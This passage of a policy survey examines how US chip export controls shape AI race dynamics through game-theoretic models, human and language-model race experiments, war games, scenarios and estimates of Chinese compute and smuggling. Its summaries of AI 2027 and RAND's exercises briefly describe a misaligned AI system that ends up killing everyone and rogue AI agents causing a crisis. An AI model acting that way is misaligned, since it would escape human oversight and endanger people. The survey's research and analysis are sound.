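| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 17.8 |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. At a gap of 0.3, racing against a paused rival would raise the leader's chance of winning only from 95% to 99%, while making every win dangerous. Racing would raise the laggard's chance from 5% to 18%. The laggard would also face a 15% risk of disaster if it won, but it has less to lose because it would rarely win safely by pausing.

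The next table shows the total risk of disaster for three values of C. Where it gives two figures, there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both sides pause and one in which both race, and which one they reach depends on trust.

| Gap | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 0% or 15% | 0% or 15% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0% or 15% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 5.7% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |

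Suppose C is 3 and a chip control widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.2. The leader now pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. The laggard has a 38% chance of winning, so the total risk is 5.7%. If both sides had been racing before, the control cuts the risk by more than half. If they had both been pausing, the control ends the mutual pause and raises the risk from zero to 5.7%.

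At C = 1, the same control achieves nothing, because both sides still race. The leader won't pause until the gap reaches about 0.22. At C = 5, even a very weak laggard prefers to join a pause, and a modest gap helps by making the leader willing to go first. In this example, widening the gap risks breaking a pause unless the laggard thinks a disaster would be more than about 4.2 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

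A control could also change what the laggard expects to get if it loses. A laggard 0.1 behind would join a pause at any C above 1.65 if the loser kept 30% of the prize, but only above 2.8 if the loser got nothing. So with C at 2, a control that convinced Beijing it would be shut out of the benefits entirely would rule out a pause that was otherwise possible, even if the gap did not change.

Roussel and colleagues use the model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely, citing open letters, opinion polls, the international declaration signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These suggest that people have become more worried, but a government can set up a safety institute and still act as though C were 1.

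### When the leader profits from speed itself

In the models so far, a leader with nothing to fear from rivals has little reason to hurry. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches different conclusions because the firms in its model earn more as their AI improves, whether or not a rival is close behind.

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g < 1. If the more capable firm's AI exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at the smaller rate β. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping the more capable AI at the safety threshold.

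In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level on the safety threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both possible equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

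With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A firm that slows down gives up profit growth, but if its rival slows down in response, it avoids the damage the rival's progress would have done. Pacing can therefore continue at a lower risk when each firm expects the other to reciprocate.

When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the follower always develops at full speed, and the leader may give up its lead by waiting for the follower to catch up, after which the two pace together. With the same numbers, a λ of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, a leader on the safety threshold does better by waiting if it is less than 0.29 ahead, and by racing forever if its lead is bigger. A larger lead therefore makes the leader less careful, the opposite of what happens in the frontrunner–laggard game.

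A chip control might widen that lead or lower the follower's maximum speed. If the follower could no longer develop faster than g, it would never catch up with a pacing leader, so the leader could not expect waiting to bring about joint restraint. The leader would slow down only if λ exceeded the higher cutoff of 1, so at 0.9 it would race. Fudenberg and Koh had companies in mind, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The result is weaker for a government, because it would lose more than future profits in a disaster.

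In their model, hidden progress also makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's internal AI becomes visible to its rival, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a lag, the firm can secretly speed up and build a lead before the rival responds. With the same numbers, pacing can be sustained if the lag is no more than about 0.61 of the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. If λ is 0.7 instead of 0.9, that limit falls to about 0.20. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag. Chip controls might lengthen it if they lead Chinese developers to hide how much compute they have and how they use it.

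### How much of the hurry comes from rivals

Even if a control slows Chinese developers, American ones still compete with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much of their speed comes from that competition. Its model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research and always puts 5% into safety. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but faster research leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate.

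The key quantity is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will accept it. For each of N identical laboratories, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning. With three laboratories the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience and 0.5 from the fact that each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger. The other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. A common rule chosen for the joint benefit of all three would have a hurdle of only 0.25%.

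In the baseline, racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly and the chance is still 57%.

These figures describe a scenario, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At a more cautious 25%, the hurdle falls to 1.7% and the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest's share of the gap also depends on the order in which one removes the causes. In the baseline, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it second closes 39%. More fundamentally, the model sets κ to whatever value makes laboratories choose to spend half of their compute on research,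 rather than using an observed value, so the contest accounts for whatever the other two causes leave unexplained.

The model covers laboratories within one country, but its formula for the contest can show what happens when a control sets back one of three competitors. If the third laboratory is Chinese and a control delays it by a year, the contest part of the hurdle for the two American laboratories falls only from 7.5% to about 7.3%, because each still has a close rival at home. If the control removed the third laboratory, the hurdle would fall to 5% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. In this model, a control has to do much more than delay a Chinese competitor to slow American companies.

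Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes instead that each new laboratory brings its own compute. If each also adds its own danger, laboratories may each do less research as the field becomes more crowded, but the total risk still rises in all the paper's calculations. Both models therefore support using controls to keep the number of contenders small. But that number would not fall if Chinese developers who had relied on a few shared suppliers built separate chip and AI programmes.

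Open publication is another way to remove the contest. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. The paper does not consider what foreign rivals would do with those findings, which matters a great deal for chip controls.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) considers the related question of whether to publish a finished model's weights. Withholding them delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. Capable adversaries might steal the model, copy it through its outputs or use a foreign alternative, while defenders with few resources might have to wait. In the paper's baseline case, adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After a year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have one.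 Withholding the weights gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted publication, and finds that each is best under some set of assumptions. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish, since published weights cannot be recalled and publication also helps opportunistic criminals who would otherwise have no model.

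By the same reasoning, chip controls will cause the longest delays for the developers who are worst at finding substitutes, whether smuggled chips, rented chips or Huawei chips. If a reckless developer is more willing to smuggle, or has more help from its government, the controls could give it an advantage over more careful developers in China even while slowing the country as a whole.

### Why the models disagree about a larger lead

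| Model | Effect of a larger lead on the leader | Effect on the laggard | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2013 model | More careful | More careful, unless losing is as bad as disaster | The laggard loses for certain, and to a safer winner |
| *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* | Very careful if the lead is huge | May cut corners if the lead is moderate | Compute has to pay for both speed and safety |
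| Tan | More careful if it can verify the lead | May sprint near the end | The loser gets nothing |
| Roussel and colleagues | More careful | Less careful | The laggard can win by luck |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Less careful if the risk is moderate | Develops at full speed anyway | Capability earns profits without a race |

The models reach different conclusions about the laggard mainly because they differ on whether it can still win. In the 2013 model the weaker team cannot, so its best hope is that the winner will be safe. In models where luck can decide the race, a laggard has little to lose by taking risks. These models seem more realistic on this point because real AI development involves plenty of luck. Chip controls are therefore likely to make the restricted side less careful, unless it greatly fears disaster or falls so far behind that it stops trying.

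The effect of a larger lead depends on why the leader is hurrying. If it fears being overtaken, a larger lead reduces the pressure. If it wants the profits, weapons or medicines that better AI would bring, a larger lead may only make it safer to go on racing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* acknowledges that, even in its most favourable result, a huge advantage might not make a developer perfectly safe if it valued having advanced AI sooner for its own sake. American companies surely have both motives. The controls combine an expensive supply of compute for one side with a leader that profits from speed, and none of the models includes both.

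Researchers have measured only a few of the quantities that determine these results. They have good evidence for how performance grows with compute, but much less for how safety changes with it. Nobody has measured θ, the rate at which safety gets harder as AI improves, or how much time a developer saves by being careless, how strongly a head start affects who wins, or how a government would weigh a safe defeat against a disaster. The 15% and 75% risks of catastrophe are judgements, and nobody knows how many months of lead a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 represents.

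## Race games, war games and scenarios

Nobody can observe a race to AGI before it happens, so people use games and scenarios to study one. Researchers have paid volunteers to run imaginary companies in a laboratory race, and policy organisations have asked officials to act out AI crises. Other writers have published detailed scenarios of how a race might go, including what a government with a narrow lead would do.

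### A laboratory race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers who each ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units to Safe's 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 to Safe's 0.6 against an Unsafe rival. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

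Only winners, including those who tied, risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 30% risk.

The table gives a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

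| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

The game gives a large reward for a tiny lead. A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe, and it adds little risk. Even at the 90% maximum, it raises expected earnings from 59 units to 99.

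Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

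The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. For example, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after both had played Safe would choose it about 65% of the time if the rival had played Unsafe instead. However, some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. When the analysis gives each pair its own level of recklessness, the association falls by more than half and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

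The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate runs in the opposite direction, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

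This matters for chip controls because a control puts one side behind whether or not it has been careful. In the experiment, both players could move equally fast, so a player fell behind only by choosing Safe more often than the rival. A better test would give one player, chosen at random, shorter steps and see how both responded. The experiment also held the competition constant, and a setback affected only the player who had it. It can show that people react to a rival's recklessness more than to the stated odds of a setback, at least when playing for £2, but not how they would behave if one player's mistake could ruin both.

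### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models into the same game. The next table compares the share of Unsafe choices by five models with those of people and with the prediction of an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. (The human figures leave out the first round.)

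| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Two Claude models were more cautious on average than people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 22% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, a pattern closer to the evolutionary prediction than to human behaviour.

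Each model also varied much less in how it played than people did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort 760 five-round histories into groups of similar ones, and it found eleven groups. People's histories appeared in all eleven, while all of Opus 5's fell into two. A war game that used copies of one model in place of human players would therefore miss much of the variety in how people play.

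Pham and colleagues told some models in their instructions how willing their company's executive was to take risks, on a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with play. A model's caution in this game may therefore depend more on its instructions than on any stable preference.

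It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but only 22% of the time correctly worked out the state of the race after a round. The larger models may well do better, but Pham and colleagues did not give them the same test.

Pham and colleagues' experiments with three to five players show why it is hard to tell how being behind affects a player's choices. When no executive was described, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led. When the executive was described as bold, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it led. They suggest that players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front, so the leaders include more reckless players even if leading doesn't make anyone reckless. The same problem affects the human data.

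### Intelligence Rising

War games give players far more options than Safe and Unsafe. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies, and facilitators decide what follows from their choices. It grew out of an earlier role-play that its designers described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). They had run 30 events by then and intended the game for people who worked on AI policy or wanted to. Intelligence Rising's facilitators later looked back on 43 games over four years.

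Players regularly tried to acquire AI researchers, computing power and data. They often negotiated international agreements, but these were fragile. Weak cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could overturn a team's plans. American companies and officials clashed over autonomous weapons and usually settled by bargaining over policy or resources.

The facilitators' main lesson about chips was that supply chain disruptions slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable. Export controls are a deliberate disruption of this kind, though much milder than a war that closed Taiwan's factories. The lesson fits both the supporters' hope for a delay and the critics' fear of instability. After running the games, the facilitators were significantly more worried that fear of a rival's AI could lead to a direct military conflict.

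These are the impressions of the game's facilitators, whose judgement can produce such patterns. If they believe that a chip shortage delays a country's AI by a year, it will do so in every game they run. The players' responses to the delay are better evidence, because the players are not following the facilitators' theory. Even then, 43 games can show that a chip shortage might lead to a crisis, but not how likely that is.

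### RAND's AGI crises

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has built a series of exercises around a single emergency. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the version most relevant to chip controls, which RAND ran six times. Participants advised the president of the United States, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

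Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. That is about five times what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for help.

Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, because their advice depended on the answer. Those who believed it would recommended more aggressive action, even though this would bypass normal government procedures. When discussing what was holding American companies back, participants often favoured more investment and looser energy rules. They also saw ways to give companies access to sensitive or classified data.

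Their views on safety divided them too. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The safety case for chip controls needs a government to hold China back and then let its own developers slow down, but in the exercises, participants who wanted to do one tended not to want to do the other.

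The exercise also suggests that a new export control would come too late to do much, because a country that plans to finish AGI within 12 months presumably already has most of the chips it needs. Controls imposed years earlier might have made the programme impossible, but officials would have had to impose them before they knew whether there was a race.

RAND's other exercises concern disasters rather than competition. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated crisis with rogue AI agents, after which participants wanted better ways to analyse AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. A third (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises on the misuse of AI in biology, including the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. In total, 119 officials, analysts and other experts took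 part. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played cabinet members.

Girven says the aim of RAND's series of games is preparedness, not prediction. The games can expose gaps, such as a government being unable to check a company's claim to have built AGI. But the choice of emergency shapes the discussion. An exercise that opens with a Chinese crash programme encourages participants to think about beating China, and nobody in the room represents the Chinese government. To learn how chip controls affect participants' decisions, RAND could run paired sessions that differ only in whether China is short of chips.

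### AI 2027 and events since

The writers of a scenario choose every move, so they can follow a chain of causes across years of events without a player doing something unexpected. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. Its readers include JD Vance, the American vice president.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. American chip controls and the Chinese government's late start leave China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The controls slow China down but also give it a stronger reason to steal. In response, Beijing concentrates its developers' chips in one national project and, in early 2027, steals OpenBrain's best model.

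By October 2027, the Chinese project is about two months behind, and OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that their newest system is misaligned. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, they continue because they fear losing the lead, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they narrowly vote to slow down. The government then takes computing power from other American companies and gives it to OpenBrain, which lets OpenBrain rebuild its system more safely and still stay ahead of China. Humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

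Both endings of AI 2027 start from the same chips and the same two-month lead. In the scenario, the lead therefore helps only if someone chooses to use it to slow down, and even then OpenBrain, the fictional leading developer, needs more chips from its domestic rivals. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ instead in whether America has defended its lead in computing power. Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter controls, and it chose which two futures to compare.

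*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026, though the blog's author helped write the scenario and is hardly a neutral judge. *AI 2027* is less accurate about the industry. In the scenario, OpenBrain is clearly ahead of its American competitors, but in 2026 several companies are close together, and two of them separately found the recent cryptographic weaknesses. Washington has also been less consistent about chips than the scenario suggests, having allowed sales of the H200 to China.

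The scenario's theft in early 2027 and its vote that October matter most to the case for chip controls, but nobody can compare them with real events yet. A good forecast about coding agents does little to confirm what a frightened committee would decide, because the forecast follows from technical trends while the decision depends on a few people. The scenario is more useful for finding decisions that a government could prepare for, such as who would have the authority to stop an AI company when a rival is two months behind.

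### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published a very different scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation, which the team presents as plausible enough to aim for. Tremlett (2026) lists the authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

In *Plan A*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. They make a verified agreement that bans runaway self-improvement, then spend a decade cautiously working on alignment and spreading the benefits of AI widely enough that no small group controls them. They also try to keep the process reversible. Progress is still fast by ordinary standards, since by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs.

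Computing power is central in this scenario too, but the two governments agree to limit how both sides use it. Each government can check what the other is doing, so Beijing would not have to trust American companies to use a lead well. The export controls might help bring about such an agreement by giving Washington something to offer, or hinder it by convincing Beijing that Washington wants a permanent lead. The scenario doesn't show which is more likely, because its authors decided in advance that the two countries would agree.

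They also had to consider cheating. Suppose one country hides 100,000 AI chips from inspectors. If the declared projects have many times that number, the hidden project gives the country little strategic advantage. If the world had instead dismantled its chip supply chain, the same hidden chips might be among the most powerful left. A stricter limit on computing power can therefore make a small violation more dangerous.

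Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have attacked the plan, rejecting the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The case for the plan does not depend on that idea, since a moderate chance of extinction would be reason enough for a delay. A more practical objection is that the two governments may never agree to it. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo discussed the most likely alternatives to his plan, both good and disastrous, and again presented the plan as a proposal.

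## Measurements of China's computing power and of the American lead

Researchers can measure how much computing power China has and how far its models trail American ones, both of which the games and scenarios had to assume. *AI 2027* assumed that China had about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Estimates of China's actual share range from 5% to 15%, partly because researchers count different things.

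### Counting computing power

Because chips vary widely in speed, researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents instead of just counting them. They divide each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, a method described in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s and Huawei's Ascend 950 as about half of one. The measure ignores memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. It probably overstates Huawei's computing power, since Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's.

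By May 2026 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that this share had fallen over time.

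Estimates based on where chips are located give China more computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a study of customs records, which found that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 15% for China's share. It also cites a Chinese figure for June 2025 of 788 billion billion 16-bit operations per second, equal to the combined top speed of about 800,000 H100s. The Chinese figure may include many older or idle chips, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the American estimates.

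All these estimates show a large gap. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million.

### Legal imports and Huawei's chips

China's largest legal chip purchase in recent years was Nvidia's H20. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. The H200 has added much less computing power so far. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China since Washington agreed in December 2025 to allow them.

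American export controls don't fully explain that low number. After Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Rhodium Group describes the Chinese government as trying to do without American chips in order to become self-reliant. Some of China's shortage is therefore Beijing's own choice.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks it could be 6% at most.

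Memory limits Huawei's chip output more than anything else. Huawei stockpiled South Korean high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of this year's chips use slower, ordinary memory, and Huawei sells them for the part of inference that depends least on memory speed. Chinese high-bandwidth memory will be enough for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

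Huawei also depends on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon in each package and by wiring more chips together. It sells a system that links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. These methods use more power and cost more, and larger packages are more likely to contain a fault. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, but Nvidia expects to do this in 2028.

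An earlier forecast has held up well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. It still put the computing power of Huawei's output at only 5% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% by 2027. Epoch AI now thinks that Huawei did make 800,000, but the gap remained because the chips are weak.

China's shortages are in memory and chipmaking machines, the two areas where American and allied rules apply. This is the best evidence that the controls have had an effect.

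### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's total.

Epoch AI combines two methods to estimate chip smuggling into China. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 280,000 H100-equivalents leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China, where selling such chips is legal, by the amount each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000.

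The most important and least certain number in the first method is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If the known cases delivered 130,000 H100-equivalents and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 520,000. The total is 1.3 million if they detect a tenth, and about 160,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI's central value of a quarter is a reasonable guess based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, not a measurement of chip smuggling.

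Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. One is an American prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other involves roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors could not at first find at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

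Other estimates are similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its dealers in much the same way as CNAS.

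Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the prices in the $2.5 billion prosecution, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. Records of individual purchases reveal far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months.

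The controls affect how much smuggling occurs. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. A tighter rule therefore reduces China's supply by less than the amount of legal trade it ends.

### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose customers include investors and chip and data-centre companies. In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues wrote there that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. They infer this because the countries that make AI servers have long shipped many more than data centres outside China appear to have installed.

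The main public evidence from Nanos and colleagues is that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of that difference has an innocent cause, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them. A Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues reply that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, much too high for ordinary servers.

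The price is good evidence that many of the machines contain AI chips, but it doesn't establish the total. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in the public statistics for 2026. If a server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that is about 220,000 chips. A modern Nvidia chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so these would use a little under half a gigawatt. The rest of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must come from other years, other routes or the private data that SemiAnalysis sells to its subscribers.

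Still, the figure is compatible with Epoch AI's. A gigawatt and a half would run about 1.1 million H100s, or enough B200s to match 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate was the equivalent of 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and it would pass 1.1 million by the end of 2026 if smuggling continued at its 2025 rate.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, and in May 2025 he had said that he saw no evidence of it. He also told the senators that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them,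 and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Huang's admission is credible because it was against his company's interest, but he did not say how many chips had been diverted. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers that number the most important thing the hearings could have established, and says Huang could not or would not provide it.

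### Rented chips

Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026, is even harder to measure because cloud companies don't publish what each customer uses. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that American cloud providers own, subtracts what American AI companies rent, and concludes that Chinese customers could be using anything from 670,000 to 9 million. The upper figure is what might be available to them, so their actual use is probably much lower.

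*Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian article citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented computing power at one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before BIS issued its November rule on remote access. Washington had begun to study such rentals by August, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nanos and colleagues mention reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are now trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for such projects.

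The table puts the central estimates side by side.

| Computing power available to China | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | to the end of 2025 | about 1.2 million |
| Smuggled into China | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| H200s imported legally | December 2025 to November 2026 | about 40,000 |
| Made by Huawei | 2026 | 880,000 |
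| Rented abroad | 2026 | about 1 million (670,000 to 9 million) |

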